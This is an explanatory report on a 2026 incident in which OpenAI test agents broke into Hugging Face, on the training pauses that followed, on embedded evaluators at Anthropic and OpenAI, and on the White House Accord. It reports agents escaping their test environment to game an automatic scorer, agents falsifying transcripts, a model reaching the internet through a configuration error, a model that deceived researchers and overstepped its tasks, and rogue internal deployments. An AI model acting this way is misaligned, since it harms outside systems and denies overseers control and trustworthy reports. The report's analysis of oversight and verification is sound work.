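In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an outsider's pre-release test would not have covered it. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in training, and OpenAI limited one release and cancelled another. Outsiders could confirm the break-in much more easily than the pauses.

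### The break-in and the investigation

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began on 8 July. The agents were taking a hacking test, with some safeguards disabled, in an environment OpenAI had meant to seal off. They reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warnings. On 27 June they traced an alert to the same kind of test as the one behind the break-in and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had compromised an internal service and took the service offline, but the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the break-in.

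OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published reports on the attack on Hugging Face on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two of the three investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

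The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone after its comments. The report states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but the investigators did not examine OpenAI's planned repairs, so it is no evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

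METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions. Besides the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

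The victim of a break-in has its own evidence, so Hugging Face could examine its systems without OpenAI's permission, and the other organisations can do the same now that they know to look. No victim holds similar evidence of a pause in training, and the developer normally has the only complete record of it.

### Six decisions

| What the company announced | What outsiders could observe | What rested on its word | What record would settle it |
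|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks (18 August) | Existing products stayed on sale | Whether training stopped, when, and for which models | Compute logs for each training job |
| OpenAI had held its largest run until 28 August (1 September) | Nothing | Whether the run had already begun, and whether it met new safety requirements before the restart | Compute logs and the minutes approving the restart |
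| Anthropic had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks (31 August) | Nothing about the training | Which environments, and the dates | Compute logs and Anthropic's risk ratings for its environments |
| OpenAI would limit GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features to testers (1 September) | How the public version responds to hacking requests | Who the testers are, and what staff can use | Access logs and the list of approved testers |
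| OpenAI would pause training and tool use for its most capable models (late September) | OpenAI kept launching products | Whether training and internal use stopped | Compute logs and internal access logs |
| OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | The model did not go on public sale | Why, and whether staff still use it | Decision minutes, access logs and staff testimony |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for customers. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI gave no start or end date and described the pause in the past tense, so outsiders apparently heard about it only after it had ended. Some research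 and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune (2026).

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that its "largest planned" reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company had "restarted" the run on 28 August. "Restarted" implies that the run had begun before the hold, but "planned" suggests it may not have, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI interrupted valuable work or started late on a run that might not have been ready anyway. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

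On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed its own pause but gave its length only as several weeks, so outsiders can't tell whether it had begun when Anthropic made that claim. The pause has presumably ended, but the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September doesn't show when, because Anthropic may have trained the model before the pause.

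#### GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, meaning Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. It began releasing the rest of the model two days later.

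Outsiders can check part of this by asking Astra for help with hacking. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and independent testers can make their own attempts. Outsiders can't check which testers have the unrestricted features, because OpenAI declined to name them, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that the release was some weeks late, but outsiders couldn't measure the delay because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

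Some of the evidence for releasing Astra was just as hard to check. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model would go after forbidden targets when its task was very hard or impossible. On 1 September it reported that Sol did so in 56% of cases. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 48% for what appears to be the same test. Astra scored zero both times. The difference in Sol's figures may have an ordinary explanation, such as a change to the test between the two posts, but outsiders can't rerun the test to find out.

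#### The September pause

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. Late that month, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models. It restarted training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

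OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. For 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 that outsiders can't see whether a developer is training a model. OpenAI's product launches would not have shown whether the pause had ended, because the company had released two other GPT-6 models during it.

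Part of OpenAI's account has outside support. The company said it used the pause to have AI agents attack its own training environments, and that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This makes it more likely that the security work took place, but it doesn't confirm that training paused, because a company can look for flaws in one set of computers while it trains a model on another.

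OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access. METR and Redwood Research had separately reported weaknesses in its internal monitoring, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

#### The cancelled model

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

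That is a safety problem, but it would also annoy paying customers. Minutes of the decision might show which concern mattered more. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Gray Swan has measured how often the new model exploits loopholes, but there is no comparable public figure for GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI reduced the problem.

Employees can also keep using a model after its launch is cancelled. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that limited internal use of another model had revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company had paused access. Outsiders learned of both the use and the pause from OpenAI.

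### What the records could prove

A company's total computing use would not show whether it had paused training. OpenAI spent a vast amount of computing power on the agents that attacked its own systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, so its data centres could have stayed busy even if training had paused. A reviewer would need a log showing which model each job involved, what kind of work it was and when it ran.

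The reviewer would also have to trust the log. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. They saw no sign that the agents meant to fool people rather than the automatic scorer. Even so, a reviewer would want copies of the logs that neither the agents nor the managers under review could edit.

Employees could confirm a pause without any of this, but they may now be more reluctant to talk to outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports the reasons they say the company gave. Tomek Korbak said it objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni said it accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang said it cited her access to an executive's email.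 She said the access was left over from recruiting work and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it never fires people for raising concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, employees now have a reason not to tell an assessor that a supposedly paused run never stopped, which lowers *p*, the chance of discovery.

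### Pressure from investors and rivals

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public while they made these decisions. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its listing until 2027, while Anthropic's stock-market debut was days away, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). News that raised or lowered OpenAI's valuation by 1% would change it by $12.5 billion. For comparison, experts told Fortune in August that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

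Investors might punish the company for falling behind a rival, but also for another break-in. A short training pause costs little revenue at first because customers keep paying for existing models, whereas a cancelled launch gives them an immediate reason to consider a competitor. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra with a benchmark on which it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model.

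Announcing a pause can be good for business. Fortune (2026) observed in September that the two companies appeared to be competing over which was more attentive to safety. If nobody can check, a company can get the same credit for a partial pause as for a complete one. There is no evidence that either company invented or exaggerated its pause, but their announcements would be stronger evidence of restraint if a false one carried a serious risk of exposure.

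A company that sells shares in the United States can be liable for materially false statements in its prospectus, so a claim there about paused training would be stronger evidence than the same claim in a blog post.

### Restraint without law, or restraint on the company's own terms

Supporters of voluntary action can point to real results. OpenAI delayed its largest run, withheld a model it had planned to sell and found weaknesses in almost every service that still linked its training environments to the internet. It also accepted a continuing demand on its computing, estimating that its new monitoring used about 20% as much as the work being monitored. OpenAI did all this within about three months of the attack. The European Commission, which has legal powers, had still not opened formal proceedings by early December.

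California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and according to Axios, OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI could therefore have faced a penalty for ignoring the framework, though it didn't mention the law in its August or September posts on the pauses. It cited no such requirement when it explained the two-week training pause.

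Critics can reply that OpenAI decided what to pause, for how long and what would count as safe enough to continue. Its judgement was not reliable. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, and within about a month another model escaped onto the internet. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it was changing the standard outsiders would use to judge its next decision. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so its pause in August tells outsiders little about when it would stop again.

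The pauses probably reduced the danger, because the companies fixed weaknesses that their own agents had found or exploited. But the critics are right that the companies controlled the pauses. OpenAI could have answered some of their criticism with little effort by publishing the start date and the conditions for a restart, then announcing the restart the day it happened. An outsider with access to the job logs could then have confirmed that training had stopped between those dates.

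## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can see a developer's job logs only if the developer agrees or the law lets them demand access. In October 2026 Anthropic let a team from METR work inside the company as embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with access close to an employee's. In November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations.

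In its early work in 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to publish its findings. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it later asked readers not to regard those tests as audits.

### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

In summer 2025 Anthropic drafted a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It used "sabotage" to mean a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, poison its successors' training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low and asked METR to check its reasoning.

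METR received the unredacted draft on 20 August, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out ten weeks later. Anthropic also supplied a critique by one of its teams, sample data from its tests, and its evidence for deciding that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that it had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, which might teach the model to hide its intentions.

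A company can answer a questionnaire falsely, so METR took two precautions. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one person can't know everything that happens at a company like Anthropic.

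METR achieved more with its follow-up questions. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but nobody outside the company could have corrected it from public documents. METR couldn't directly verify some other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

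METR agreed that the risk was very low but raised three significant and nine minor objections. An earlier draft of its review had six significant and 17 minor objections, many of which Anthropic addressed before publication.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced secrecy against the public interest, and whether any of them affected its disagreements with Anthropic. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. Anthropic had the right to review METR's document before publication but changed nothing.

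### The reviews of 2026

METR was less favourable in May 2026, when it examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

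That month METR also published a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The main finding, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, was that agents at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

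A company has less reason to fear bad publicity from a joint study if its main rivals face the same questions at the same time. But each of the four companies still had to agree to take part.

OpenAI then tried giving evaluators closer access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI escorted them on site. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. These terms were less open than those Anthropic had given METR a year earlier, though METR and Redwood said they expected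 more openness in future.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to embed independent evaluators at his company too, and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

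The companies were more guarded in private. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

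Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic had already named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an ambitious role in which evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, talk to employees and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic admitted that many details were still unsettled.

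The METR arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, was more concrete. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

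The last exclusion could matter. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked whether the model did an unusual amount of computation between one visible word and the next, because a model that did could do reasoning that nobody can read. The answer may depend on the architecture, so METR might still have to rely on Anthropic's word for it.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic lists four conditions for evaluating frontier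 models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. By that standard SecureBio doesn't yet qualify, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom after this review.

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on its models late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again.

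METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it will see checkpoints and monitoring records. If this is the run that OpenAI says it held back until 28 August, those records might also show when the run stopped and restarted. But OpenAI asked METR to look for misbehaviour by the model, which is a separate job from checking the company's announcements.

The table compares four of the arrangements:

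| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or carried out | July–August | September | October | November |
| Staff | 2 | A dedicated team | 6 | 6 |
| Duration | 3 weeks | Spending planned over 5 years | No end date reported | 4 months |
| Systems seen | Internal code and documents | "Comparable to an employee's", with details unsettled | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Selected models, code, training data and test results |
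| Who sets the questions | Limited to internal monitoring | The partners named model tests, alignment and safeguards | METR | Four agreed claims |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | Anthropic | METR | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment that does not depend on results |
| Redaction | OpenAI decides, and the evaluators can't disclose it | Unsettled in September | Narrow categories, which METR may criticise publicly | Confidential material, with its effect explained |
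| Unfavourable findings | Broad summary only | More limited rights than METR's | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |

### Apollo's terms

Apollo will test four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
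4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

It makes sense to examine test results, records of internal use and training data together, because each covers a weakness in another. A clean test result is weak evidence if the model recognised the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting. Records of internal use avoid part of this problem, because the model was doing real work. If those records are incomplete, the training data may still show whether OpenAI rewarded the wrong behaviour.

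None of the four claims is a promise about OpenAI's own conduct. Apollo could confirm all of them without learning whether OpenAI ran its safety tests on time or restarted training before its safeguards were ready.

Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Readers may therefore have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence, though Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo has defended this kind of arrangement, arguing that an independent reviewer can make a developer's claim more credible by studying sensitive material and reporting only the conclusion.

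The strictest rule concerns what employees say. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues used a new model for a week before it had passed its safety review. If the access logs show this, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest that the engineer is right. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined a request for an attestation and how this limits its conclusions.

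The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, since the engineer might have misunderstood what a colleague was doing or not known about an exemption. But it is weakest when outsiders most need testimony, such as when a manager tells a team in person to skip a test and nobody writes it down.

A refusal to attest would be some evidence of a problem, but not enough to conclude that there is one. In a hypothetical case, employees make 100 relevant statements, ten of which reveal a serious problem. OpenAI declines to attest to nine of those ten, but also to 27 of the 90 harmless ones because they touch on trade secrets. Only nine of the 36 refusals, or 25%, conceal a problem, compared with 10% of all the statements. OpenAI also has a legal reason to be cautious, because California's attorney general sued it around the time of the announcement over the Hugging Face incident and others, and a formal attestation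 could be used as evidence.

Mowshowitz reports that the Apollo team will work inside OpenAI for four months. Even if the work began on the day of the announcement, it would last until mid-March 2027, well after the White House Accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

### Independence

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that its payment should not depend on its findings. In October Reuters described what appears to be the same letter, which by then had more than 200 signatures. The signatories also called for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and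 be safe from retaliation.

Accenture probably fails the test on other business. It earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has partnered with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. A damning report on Claude could cost both companies sales.

The evaluation fee is a smaller concern. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. If all of it went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Anthropic concedes that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, much as a central fund paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

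OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

METR comes closer to meeting the letter's criteria because it accepts no payment for its assessments. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from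 AI companies or their executives, though it acknowledges on its website that it accepts free use of their models.

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still fear losing access. METR and Redwood admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face incident. They stood by their findings, but a reader can't tell how much more critical the report would otherwise have been.

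There is also some evidence that evaluators can criticise a company without ending the relationship. Five months after METR rejected the reasoning in part of Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. That is only one case, and Anthropic had just publicly promised to embed evaluators, so dropping the best-known one would have looked bad.

Anthropic compares METR's team with the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the government, can demand records by law and stay whether or not the bank likes their conclusions. Anthropic chose METR and could ask it to leave. Whether the money comes from industry is a less important difference, because the main supervisor of American national banks covers its costs with fees from those banks, but a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a report. METR has one advantage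 over bank examiners, which is that it can publish, while their reports are normally confidential.

The teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR would struggle to send many more because it has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Placing six at each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take more than 70% of its staff.

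One remedy is for governments to license evaluators. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft part of the FRONTIER Act. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". In September California's governor signed two bills that Anthropic and OpenAI supported. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors.

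### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators when it fired the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang. In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that the company had objected to his dealings with METR only verbally and without giving details. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.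 In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, the three researchers wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

OpenAI replied the next day, again denying that it had fired the three researchers for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said it forgives good-faith mistakes and remained committed to embedding assessors. It declined to discuss the evidence because it generally keeps employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

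Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak could have raised unwelcome concerns and broken a rule about what to send METR. It would help settle the question to see the messages, the written policy and how OpenAI treated other employees who had done the same thing, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, which counts against that fear but doesn't explain why OpenAI fired him.

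### Why evaluators need to talk to staff

Evaluators can use logs to learn what happened only if they know which logs exist. An employee can tell them that a list of training runs is missing one, or that meeting minutes leave out an argument. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

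Suppose a company announces that it has paused all training, but one in ten of its engineers knows that one run continued. An evaluator who interviews ten engineers at random has a 65% chance of meeting at least one who knows (1 − 0.9^10). If fear keeps half of those who know from speaking, the chance of hearing about the run falls to 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If the company picks the ten and leaves out everyone who knows, the chance is zero. The chance of discovery *p* depends on who chooses the interviewees and on what employees think will happen to them if they speak.

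Anthropic's employees can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so such an employee would be unable to report a manager without the company knowing first. By contrast, METR had asked developers on 14 October to allow private interviews with staff.

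Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make employees more reluctant to talk. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has confirmed his account.

OpenAI is reasonably worried about its secrets, since METR has people inside its main competitor. Barring evaluators from working for two developers would address that worry but waste expertise. Apollo argues that outside evaluators are useful partly because they can apply what they learn about deceptive models across several companies. OpenAI could instead let any employee speak to assessors in private and rely on its right to redact before publication. Some risk of leaks would remain, but assessors who can read OpenAI's source code already pose that risk.

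### Findings so far

The clearest published findings come from reviews before October, including METR's study of four companies and its criticism of Anthropic's reasoning. METR also published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, and lists a second risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October. In November, Boise State Public Radio credited outside evaluators with revealing more about the companies' work. It mentioned a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, which had alarmed some people in the field.

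These findings mostly concern what models can do and whether a company's arguments are sound. Evaluators have published much less about whether a developer kept a particular promise, although Anthropic listed checking this as one of the purposes of embedding them.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of "employee-like access". Von Arx pointed out that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Korbak called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the four organisations were good choices, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He noted that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments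 under the Accord, without mentioning that pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

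The critics are right about the current agreements. Few employees can see everything in their company, so some limits are compatible with employee-like access. But an ordinary employee can read the internal messages relevant to the job and talk to a colleague without asking permission, and OpenAI's assessors can do neither. Anthropic, a competitor with similar secrets, found broader access tolerable in its arrangement with METR.

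OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge. Outsiders could judge the next phase by whether assessors can read internal messages and speak privately to any willing employee. Apollo and METR could say publicly whether they have both kinds of access without revealing anything about OpenAI's models.

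## The 2026 White House Accord: auditors, board committees and deadlines

OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all artificial intelligence, so the Accord applies to today's models.

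Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, each of which had at least sixteen signatories.

### One page, four layers

The Accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The companies describe four layers of controls and audits that each developer should have:

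1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
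3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers models that a company never sells, which matters because a research prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The clause about hacking isn't limited to training and deployment, so it also covers tests like the one during which the break-in happened.

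The companies' promise is loosely worded. They wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a belief. The former official finds "will" only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

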